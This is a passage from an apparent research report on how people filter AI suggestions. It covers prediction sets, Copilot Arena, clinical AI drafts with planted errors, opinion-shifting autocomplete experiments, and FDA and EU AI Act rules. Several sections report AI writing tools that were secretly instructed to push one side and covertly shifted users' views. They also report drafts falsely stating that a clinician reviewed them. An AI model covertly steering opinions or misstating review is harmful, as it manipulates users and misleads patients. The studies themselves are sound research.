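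### When the options disagree

Showing several suggestions might help, because a programmer may notice an unsafe query more easily next to a safe one.

But agreement between options is only slightly reassuring if they come from the same model. In the earlier case, each option has a 10% chance of a flaw on half of the tasks and a 70% chance on the other half. With two options, exactly one is flawed on 30% of tasks, and a careful user has a chance to notice the difference. Both are sound on 45% of tasks and both are flawed on 25%. So when the options don't differ in this way, both are flawed 36% of the time (25 out of 70), not much less than the 40% rate for a single option.

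Options also often differ in harmless ways. Two safe queries can use different variable names or order their lines differently, and the user has to work out which differences matter. The number of options would be more informative if it reflected how uncertain the model was.

### How a prediction set works

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The list is short when the model is confident and long when it isn't. The most common way to build one is *conformal prediction*.

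Suppose a model identifies objects in photographs by giving each possible object a probability. To build 95% lists, a researcher takes 99 photographs that the model has not trained on and looks up the probability it gave to the *right* object in each. The researcher sorts these 99 probabilities and finds that the fifth-lowest is 0.12. From then on, the list for any new photograph consists of every object with a probability of at least 0.12:

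- If the model gives 0.97 to a mug, the list contains only the mug.
- If it gives 0.60 to a mug, 0.25 to a bowl and less than 0.12 to everything else, the list contains the mug and the bowl.
- If it gives about 0.2 to each of five objects, the list contains all five.

The method works because the new photograph is of the same kind as the others. If someone ranked all 100 photographs by the probability given to the right object, the new one would be equally likely to land in any position. It has a 5% chance of landing in the bottom five, where the list would miss the right object, and a 95% chance of landing higher. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer. It does require new cases to resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, so lists calibrated on photographs from one hospital may include the right object less than 95% of the time at another.

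### Why the guarantee does not cover the choice

The 95% describes the list, but the user has to pick one answer from it. Suppose there are 100 photographs. Fifty have a list with one object, which is always right. The other 50 have a list of three, and 45 of those lists contain the right object. The lists as a whole meet the guarantee, with 95 out of 100. The user's accuracy can still vary widely:

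| How the user picks from the lists of three | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always picks the right object if it is there | 95 |
| Picks it 60% of the time when it is there | 77 |
| Picks at random | 65 |

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In this example, the lists of three contain the right object only 90% of the time, and the user most needs help in the cases that produce these lists.

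Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists in a randomised trial with 450 people, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, one group worked alone, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a prediction set. The researchers told the last two groups how often their lists contained the right answer.

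On all three tasks, people with prediction sets were more accurate than people who always saw three options. The results for emotions show how far the choice can fall short of the list:

| Emotion task | List contains the right answer | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always three options | 94% | 55% |
| Prediction set, 2.5 options on average | 92% | 59% |

People answered wrongly in 41% of cases, but the prediction sets lacked the right answer in only 8%, so most of the errors happened with the right answer on the screen. People would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer, which was right 67% of the time. This was also true for the names, but on the photographs people with help were right more often than the model.

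Most of the benefit came from lists with a single answer, which the model gave when its confidence was high enough. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with slightly longer lists, 2.8 options on average, accuracy fell to 57%. For lists of the same length, people were about as accurate as before, but fewer lists had only one answer. A list with one answer is an ordinary single suggestion, so the trial gives more support to varying the number of options than to always offering several. The lists didn't consistently make people faster, and for some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and bandages, people with lists did worse than people without help.

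A list also leaves out information that could help the user choose. A mug and a bowl appear together whether the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 or 0.40 each. Cresswell and colleagues did not show participants these probabilities or rank the options by them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that, because of this missing information, the best way to use such a list is underdefined.

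One response to this is to forbid choices from outside the list. Cresswell and colleagues describe such a proposal by Straitouri and others, which was tested with simulated experts. In a follow-up by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, real people worked with and without the restriction, but no group worked without a list. The restriction stops people from picking answers that were excluded for good reason. It also stops them from being right when the list omits the correct answer, so if lists include the correct answer 95% of the time, accuracy can't exceed 95%.

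### Two completions side by side

For code, the largest source of evidence on choosing between options is Copilot Arena, a free VS Code extension that shows two completions from different models. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 choices over three months from 1,642 users working on their own projects. The extension had served more than 4.5 million suggestions. That is fewer than three choices per thousand suggestions, so the results describe the rare occasions when someone wanted one of the two completions.

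People may favour whichever option comes first, a tendency called *position bias*. Chi and colleagues put the completions in random order so that no model gained from it. They also report that users took a median of seven seconds to choose after the pair appeared, which they take as a sign that users considered both. But the median doesn't show how many users pressed Tab straight away, and seven seconds isn't long to read two pieces of code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which reuses these records, keeps only the cases where the user accepted the second completion, because some users may have taken the first without looking at the other.

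Neither paper reports the size of the bias in its main results, but it can be estimated because the order was random. Suppose users accept the top completion in 60% of choices. If users who compare the two completions favor neither position, then users accepted the top one without comparing in 20% of choices (20% plus half of the remaining 80% is 60%).

Showing options in random order makes the ranking of models fairer, but users can still accept the first option without reading the second. In pairs with one flawed and one sound completion, if 20% of users accept the top one unread and the rest choose the sound one three times out of four, users take the flawed completion 40% of the time when it is on top and 20% when it is below. Tools that put the most probable completion first can therefore do harm when the insecure version is more common in the training data. Putting the safer option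 first would most help the users who check least, provided that the tool can identify it.

The choices also measure preference, not security. Copilot Arena's ranking of ten models barely correlated with their ranking on standard coding benchmarks (0.1 or less) and correlated moderately (0.62) with people's votes on code in a chat window. Users evidently value things that those benchmarks miss. A study of whether comparison helps users avoid security flaws would have to label both completions in each pair for security and compare these users' choices with those of users who see only one completion.

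### Withholding doubtful suggestions

A tool could keep people from following wrong advice by staying silent when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers have mostly evaluated this idea in simulations, which assume that people who get no advice on a case decide as they would without any tool. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

Each clinician chose treatments for nine hypothetical hospital patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own treatment. The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of an AI model's predictions or only some. In the second group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced predictions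 likely to do harm.

The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. To make the test more realistic, they also withheld a few right ones, about 11% of the total withheld. The results cover the conditions that met this rule:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
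| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than without AI. Their diagnoses showed the same overall pattern. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat this condition may be more harmful than treating it unnecessarily, so a gain in overall accuracy could still leave patients worse off.

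Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Or the predictions still on screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 among those who had. This suggests that people can learn what the lack of a prediction means, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

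The overall benefit of withholding is less certain than the rise in missed treatments. The researchers compared each condition with the cases done without AI, but reported no test of the difference between 50% and 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. A real filter could not use the true diagnoses, and one that caught only half of the wrong predictions would probably recover less than this one did.

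### What carries over to code and text

Most programming tasks have many right answers, so an evaluator can't mark a program as simply right or wrong the way Kahn marked an aircraft. The evaluator can instead score one property, such as whether a search function allows SQL injection. Programmers could write or describe the function's query first, then see an unsafe suggestion and revise their work. The evaluator would count the safe queries that became unsafe.

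Researchers who randomly assign participants to see a suggestion or not don't need to collect a first answer from each one. Suppose 70 of 100 programmers write a safe query when they see no suggestion, and 50 of another 100 do so when they see an unsafe one. The suggestion then led about 20 in every 100 to write an unsafe query when they would otherwise have written a safe one, or more if it also prompted some programmers to notice a danger they would have missed. This design is closer to ordinary use, because programmers see the suggestion before they have committed to an answer.

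Prediction sets are harder to adapt because they need a fixed list of possible answers. They could work for narrow choices, such as which of six encryption settings to use. For whole functions, a tool could try to offer enough candidates that at least one is sound 95% of the time, but this would fail on some tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues found tasks on which a model produced no secure working program in 50 attempts, and lengthening the list doesn't help if the model never writes a sound option. Even if a list met the target, the user would still have to choose from it, and the results could fall anywhere between the best and worst cases for several candidates.

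Programmers also get less feedback than many of these participants. Cresswell's participants saw the right answer after every choice, so they could learn when to trust the list. A programmer who accepts an unsafe query sees it work and may not learn about the flaw for months, if ever.

Unlike Jabbour's, filters in code editors usually hide a suggestion without saying so. A programmer may not notice that anything is missing, which could make the silence less misleading. But someone who is used to the tool suggesting a permission check for every new function might assume, when none appears, that the function doesn't need one. This error of omission would raise the number of flaws that people write themselves while using the tool (part of *W*₁ in the earlier model of harm). An experiment could measure this by comparing finished programs from three groups: one with the filter on, one that also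 gets a notice whenever the filter hides something, and one with no tool.

Even a single property of prose can be hard to score. An opinion, for example, has no correct value to measure errors against. Weight of advice, the measure used with the pathologists, still works in this case because it requires only a scale on which to place the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Researchers can therefore use it to measure how far a suggestion moves a writer's stated opinion, whether or not the writer accepts any of the suggested text.

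## Experiments with writing suggestions and drafted replies

Many hospitals let patients send questions through a website or app, and software drafts a reply that a doctor or nurse can edit, send or ignore. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Unlike an opinion, a reply to a patient can be clearly wrong, so researchers can count how many errors in a draft remain after a doctor reviews it.

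### Planted errors in replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patients and edited them as needed. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
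- general advice about stomach viruses for a child who showed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each handled 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts. Assuming they added no errors of their own, each doctor therefore sent an average of about 2.7 flawed replies out of 18 (15%), compared with 22% of the drafts. These figures are rough because there were so few doctors. For example, 13 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

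Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each flawed draft and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the medical content.

Two of the errors were omissions. To notice the problem in the reply about the child, a doctor had to think about the symptoms independently, and only five of the 20 flagged it. But most doctors also missed the misspelled medicine, whereas the online workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures. Those workers checked one number at a time, while the doctors had to read a whole letter that was mostly correct.

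Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

An earlier study, by Chen, Guevara and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2024), assessed drafts that no doctor had edited. GPT-4 answered 100 hypothetical patient questions, and six radiation oncologists judged the answers. This test in autopilot mode can show how much harm the drafts could do if doctors sent every one unchanged, while Biro's simulation shows how many errors doctors let through. TechTarget quotes Bitterman, one of the 2024 study's researchers, as calling human review essential but warning that it "isn't a single solution", because doctors who come to rely on the drafts could miss harmful errors.

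### What planted errors measure

Planting errors lets researchers directly measure *f*, the share of flawed suggestions that users accept, because they know in advance which drafts are flawed. Biro and colleagues got 80 observations of a doctor handling a flawed draft from only 360 reviews.

The method can't show how often a real system makes such errors, because the researchers set that rate themselves. It also measures *f* only for the kinds of error they thought to plant.

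A simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work. No real patient could come to harm, and the doctors didn't have the long acquaintance with a patient that might have made a wrong reply stand out. They also didn't have a full inbox and waiting room, which might have led them to check even less. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot without them.

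The researchers suggest that doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This explanation fits earlier research on automation, but testing it would require comparing groups of doctors who see different proportions of flawed drafts.

### Making people give a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) measured *f* as well as *g*, the acceptance rate of sound suggestions, in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short data analysis proposal. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The other two misinterpreted possible results or proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

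One group of students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The last two rows of the table use the formula for the failure rate per accepted output.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision with a written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted (*f*) | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted (*g*) | 81% | 86% |
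| Acceptance ratio | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Flawed share of accepted suggestions, if half are flawed | 45% | 32% |
| Flawed share of accepted suggestions, if a tenth are flawed | 8% | 5% |

Without the extra step, students barely filtered out flaws, even though an on-screen note warned that AI content can include mistakes. Twenty of the 65 accepted all eight suggestions, and half of those 20 took less than 54 seconds in total, or about seven seconds per suggestion.

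Having to give a reason lowered *f* by 24 percentage points and did not lower *g*. In Beck's experiment, extra work raised *f*, because workers had to type in a correct figure only when they rejected a suggestion. Tao and colleagues required a reason for acceptances too, so accepting a flawed suggestion was no longer easier than rejecting it.

Students often gave vague reasons for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". They did not reject sound suggestions more often, so they had not simply become more negative. Many could apparently tell that something was wrong without identifying the flaw.

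With this method, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything. A doctor could perhaps spare the extra time for a few risky replies, but a programmer who sees hundreds of completions a day could not.

### Drafts in daily use

In hospitals, doctors can ignore a drafted reply, and they usually do. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts that Stanford's health system had generated between October 2024 and January 2025. Doctors had used 132 of them, or 8%. A language model labelled the errors in the drafts, using similar past messages and their replies for reference.

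| | Used drafts | Discarded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 132 | 1,438 |
| Errors found | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The errors were concentrated in 307 drafts, an average of 3.3 per draft. If flawed drafts averaged the same number of errors whether they were used or discarded, about 11 of the used drafts were flawed (8%), and 296 of the discarded ones (21%). Doctors would then have used 3.5% of the flawed drafts and 9.6% of the sound ones, an acceptance ratio of about 0.37. By this estimate, they filtered better than the students did.

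They may have done so mainly by discarding drafts with obvious faults. The errors that fell most in used drafts included incomplete answers, information about the wrong patient, the wrong name in the greeting and a lack of empathy. A few subtler errors were slightly more common in used drafts, including failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care (up by 1.1 percentage points). Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, but one or two of the 132 used drafts could account for each increase.

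The language model was also unreliable at finding errors. In a sample of 100 messages, half of them chosen because an automated check had flagged an error, a physician found errors in 57 and the model found errors in 36. Most of the difference was in errors of clinical reasoning. If the model misses the same subtle errors as busy doctors, the drafts those doctors use will look safer than they are.

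An error in a draft reaches a patient only if a doctor decides to use the draft and then fails to correct the error. The Stanford data give a rough estimate of 3.5% for the chance that a doctor uses the draft, and Biro's simulation gives about two thirds for the chance that the doctor then fails to correct the error. Together, these imply that about 2% of flawed drafts would reach a patient with the error intact. The true figure could be higher, because errors in the drafts that doctors choose to use are probably harder to spot than average.

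*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit almost all of those they used. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the software drafted a 103-word reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain, and the doctor sent a 59-word reply. The draft already ended with a statement that a named employee had reviewed and edited it, which would have been false if the employee had sent it unread.

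Clinicians prefer drafts written by newer models, which could change how often they use drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from Epic, a widely used health-record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two newer systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these needed much less editing. The study did not establish whether the newer systems' drafts were safer. Even if they were, clinicians might use so many more of them that more errors reached patients.

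Other recent results from real messages describe the drafts more than their effect on patients. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) covers a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI replies often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details. The researchers scored each reply by how closely it resembled what a doctor would write. This is an imperfect measure of safety, because a draft can differ from the doctor's reply by being more thorough.

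In a New York University study, reported in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. Rewarding time saved is risky because clinicians save the most time when they send drafts without checking them.

A doctor who discards a draft saying that a child probably has a stomach virus may still write a new reply with the same diagnosis. All these counts would treat that draft as harmless. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare replies by doctors who saw the flawed draft with replies by doctors who saw no draft. Researchers have run that kind of comparison to study effects on opinions.

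### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete tool that proposed text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the tool favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the rest. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

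A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. In posts written without the tool, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable tool were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical tool were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

The participants' stated views also moved. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable tool said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The shift was *d* = 0.22 for the favourable tool and 0.19 for the critical one, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

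Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions at all. Few noticed the slant in the suggestions, and only 10% of those who already agreed with it said the suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% did.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some had no help, some had an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. In the other, 1,097 people wrote about one of four political topics, weeks after the researchers had asked for their opinions.

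| | Jakesch and colleagues | Williams-Ceci, testing | Williams-Ceci, four topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topic | Social media | Standardised tests | Death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms, fracking |
| Compared with | Writing unaided | Writing unaided, or after reading a list of arguments | Writing unaided, and each person's earlier opinion |
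| Shift toward the tool's side | *d* = 0.22 and 0.19 | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale | Yes, with no shift among people who wrote unaided |

A half-point shift would result if half of the participants moved one step along the scale. If people would have averaged 3 without the tool and its suggestions supported a 5, an average of 3.5 would mean a weight of advice of 0.25.

### People who accepted nothing

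About 30% of the people with the autocomplete tool in the standardised testing experiment accepted none of its words, so a log of accepted suggestions would be empty for them, but their opinions still shifted. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also reports that the shift of almost half a point included people who accepted nothing. The shift among people who accepted nothing is the most direct evidence so far of exposure harm, the term *e* in the earlier model of harm.

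The evidence is weaker because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest before they started. In the experiment on social media, people who disagreed with the tool's position accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none probably began further from the tool's position than the average participant. Comparing them with everyone who wrote unaided would then make the shift look smaller than it was. Other differences, such as weaker opinions on the topic, could make it look larger.

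The experiment on four topics avoids much of this problem because the researchers could compare each person's answer with their earlier one. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that across all the topics, attitudes were closer to the AI's position even among people who used none of its text.

### Testing other explanations

Writing an argument can change the writer's mind without any AI. Psychologists have suggested, among other explanations, that people may infer what they believe from what they have written or adjust their views to match it. Writing alone can't explain these results, because the comparison groups wrote about the same questions. The groups differed in how one-sided their texts were. The suggestions may have changed opinions by getting people to write a more one-sided text, even where they used their own words.

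People may also have changed their opinions because the tool showed them arguments they hadn't heard. Some participants instead read the AI's arguments in a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of participants who saw the arguments as suggestions while writing. So new information is probably not the whole explanation. Unlike the list, the suggestions appeared repeatedly, came when the writer was looking for something to say, and continued the writer's own sentence. The experiment can't show which feature of the tool caused the larger shift.

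Haste accounts for part of the effect on the posts. In the social media experiment, writers who finished in under 160 seconds favored the tool's side most in their posts, but those who took four to six minutes still favored it (*d* = 0.34, compared with 0.5 overall).

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and acted accordingly. Only about 14% of those in the social media experiment thought it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the purpose further by mixing questions on unrelated topics into the survey.

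The researchers also told some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. A general warning may fail because people don't recognise the bias in any particular sentence. It also doesn't help them forget an argument they have already read.

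All these measurements were taken soon after the writing, so it is unknown whether the shifts last for weeks or grow with daily use. The tools were also deliberately one-sided, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of the effect of an ordinary email assistant.

A suggestion can also change someone's mind without harming them, for example by teaching them a good argument. The concern is that these suggestions presented one side, most users considered them balanced, and a company could choose the side for millions of people at once.

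### How suggestions enter text that people write themselves

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the steps in between. They analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the social media experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying a recording of each person's session.

In the interviews, people described reading a suggestion and asking themselves whether they agreed with it, instead of working out what they wanted to say. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the tool. Another disliked how positive the suggestions were about social media, rejected them and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestions still determined the subject, though not the writer's opinion. Two people reported that after several good suggestions they began to press Tab without reading to the end. Beck and colleagues found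 no such effect after three correct suggestions, and two interviews are too few to show how common it is.

The session records show a similar pattern. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and keeping in touch with friends. The odds that a topic appeared in the finished post were four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When they counted only words that writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

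Some of this association arises because the tool continues whatever the user has written, so a person already writing about bullying gets more suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not strictly causal. The comparison between the two tools gives firmer causal evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical tool wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable tool wrote more about staying connected.

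Reading the suggestions also took time. People with the tool took about 31% of their text from its suggestions on average but finished only 7.5% sooner than people without it.

A smaller experiment, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), measured how closely people's writing resembled an AI suggestion. Each of the 47 participants wrote one text with a suggestion in view and another without one. Overlap in vocabulary rose from 9.3% without the suggestion to 10.8% with it, which is barely significant, and similarity in overall meaning did not rise significantly. The clearest change was in how often a text expressed the same feeling as the suggestion about the same aspect of the subject. This measure rose from 4.0% to 9.2%, and a search for copied phrases would miss most of that influence.

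The effect came mainly from an analytical task in which the AI gave a complete answer, and was weaker in a creative task in which it offered only a framework. Tool makers could therefore reduce exposure harm by changing what a suggestion contains or when it appears. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting those that could change the argument in a sidebar. Mor Naaman, who worked on all the experiments with opinionated assistants, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI.

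### A slant that no single suggestion shows

A failure rate per accepted output is based on judging each suggestion separately, so it doesn't measure bias in the mix of suggestions a tool offers. For example, "Social media helps people stay in touch" and "Social media can make teenagers feel lonely" are both true, polite and relevant, and a reviewer would have no reason to mark either as flawed. A tool that offered only suggestions favourable to social media, like the first, would therefore have a failure rate of zero.

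Users can't easily detect this kind of bias either. Suppose a tool favours one side in 60% of its suggestions. A person who sees ten suggestions will typically see six for that side, but an unbiased tool would also produce six or more for that side 38% of the time. An evaluator with access to the tool can easily collect the 200 or so independent suggestions needed for an 80% chance of telling 60% from 50%.

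Choosing a baseline for the proportions is harder. An even split is not always neutral, since on some questions nearly all the evidence favours one side. Another possible baseline is what people write unaided. In the social media experiment, people who wrote unaided were somewhat critical, so a tool that offered equal numbers of arguments for and against would still have pulled participants toward a more favourable view.

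Proportions describe the tool, not its effect on people. To measure that effect, an evaluator has to randomly assign people to write with or without the tool and then compare their opinions. The comparison has to include people who accepted no suggestions, because leaving them out would remove the cases that acceptance records can't explain.

A tool maker can respond to this kind of flaw by blocking a whole category of suggestions, as Google did when it stopped Smart Compose, Gmail's autocomplete feature, from suggesting any gendered pronouns. Reuters reported in 2018 that a Google researcher had typed a sentence about meeting an investor, and Smart Compose had suggested "Do you want to meet him?" as the next sentence. A tool that regularly assumes investors are men spreads a stereotype, even if each user corrects the pronoun or happens to be meeting a man.

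Removing the whole class of suggestions keeps users from seeing them as well as from accepting them, and it doesn't depend on users noticing anything. But the tool then offers no pronoun even where the right one is obvious from the email. The remedy worked for pronouns because software can recognise them from a short list. No such list exists for one-sided arguments, and a tool that avoided every disputed subject would be of little use to someone writing about one.

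## What regulators and tool makers require

Google decided on its own to stop suggesting gendered pronouns, but regulators have also begun to set rules for tools that make suggestions. The rules differ in how much weight they give to the person who makes the final choice. In the United States, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation can help exempt medical software from regulation. In the European Union, human review doesn't exempt a high-risk system, and its maker must design it so that people can oversee it.

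### Lists and single answers in medical software

A US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, narrowed the definition of a medical device. Software that advises health professionals falls outside the definition, and so outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous glucose readings.
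2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance that is not legally binding. In the September 2022 version, it read the third criterion as requiring software to offer a choice. Software could offer a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but a treatment plan for a specific patient or a score for the patient's risk of a disease counted as a directive.

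The FDA's reason was automation bias, which it wrote may be more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list, because the user is more likely to accept that answer without considering other information. FDA staff repeated the argument to developers in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The only research the guidance cited for this argument was a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decisions.

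### The 2026 revision

The FDA replaced this version in January 2026. Under the new *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

| | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
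| List of options | Meets the third criterion | Meets the third criterion |
| Single recommendation | Fails it | Fails it, but no enforcement if only one option is appropriate |
| Score for long-term heart risk | Fails it | Given as an example of software the FDA will not pursue |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth |
| Statement that single answers may increase automation bias | Included | Removed |

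The FDA still defines automation bias and cites Cummings, but now only when it explains the fourth criterion, where it says that urgency makes the bias worse.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that the earlier rule forced developers to invent alternatives where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The new policy removes that problem but gives developers less certainty than a full exemption would. The FDA can withdraw its promise not to enforce the rules, either for one product or for a whole category, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026).

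The policy also depends on whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one, and the National Law Review notes that the guidance does not say how the FDA will decide this. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, although doctors can often choose between several antibiotics. In another, software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the software itself estimates how likely the alternatives are, and its estimates are too low, it will hide them in some of the cases where the doctor most needs to see them.

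### Whether the evidence supports the distinction

The experiments with several options give the 2022 rule little support. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people who always chose from three possible emotions were right less often than the model's first choice. The trial gives some support to the 2026 approach, since people did better with a model that gave one answer when it was confident and several when it wasn't. But the participants weren't clinicians, and no group saw only the model's first choice, so the trial didn't test the FDA's distinction directly.

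Showing doctors a list of options instead of one could reduce automation bias and still lead to more mistakes. Suppose a program's first choice is right for 90 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only that choice follow it in 6 of the 10 cases where it is wrong and replace it with something worse in 2 of the 90 where it is right, for a total of 8 errors. Doctors who see three options follow the wrong first choice in only 3 cases but pick a worse option in 6 of the 90 where it is right, for a total of 9. A fair test would count both the wrong suggestions doctors follow and the right ones they replace.

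The FDA's concern about urgency has better evidence. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied more on the AI when they had less time, although they did not change right answers to wrong ones more often. However, the FDA applies its rule to the *intended* use, and an urgent case can arrive through a routine channel. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, most doctors overlooked the urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

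The fourth criterion is closer to what a safety evaluation should measure, because it concerns whether professionals can check a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data, methods and test results in plain language, and says some may also need to run usability tests. It doesn't specify what share of wrong recommendations professionals should catch. A developer could measure that share by planting errors, as Biro did, and comparing clinicians who see one recommendation with those who see a list.

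### Awareness of automation bias in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop high-risk AI systems) to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling the overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

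The first of their two main criticisms is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that matter. Automation bias arises where people use the system, and it depends on their motivation and workplace as well as the system's design. A provider can't control how many cases a hospital or a bank gives each reviewer. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint competent overseers, but the duty to enable awareness of the bias applies only to the provider.

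The second criticism is that the duty is hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, someone has to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. A manager who rejects a job applicant after an AI gives a low score might have rejected the applicant anyway.

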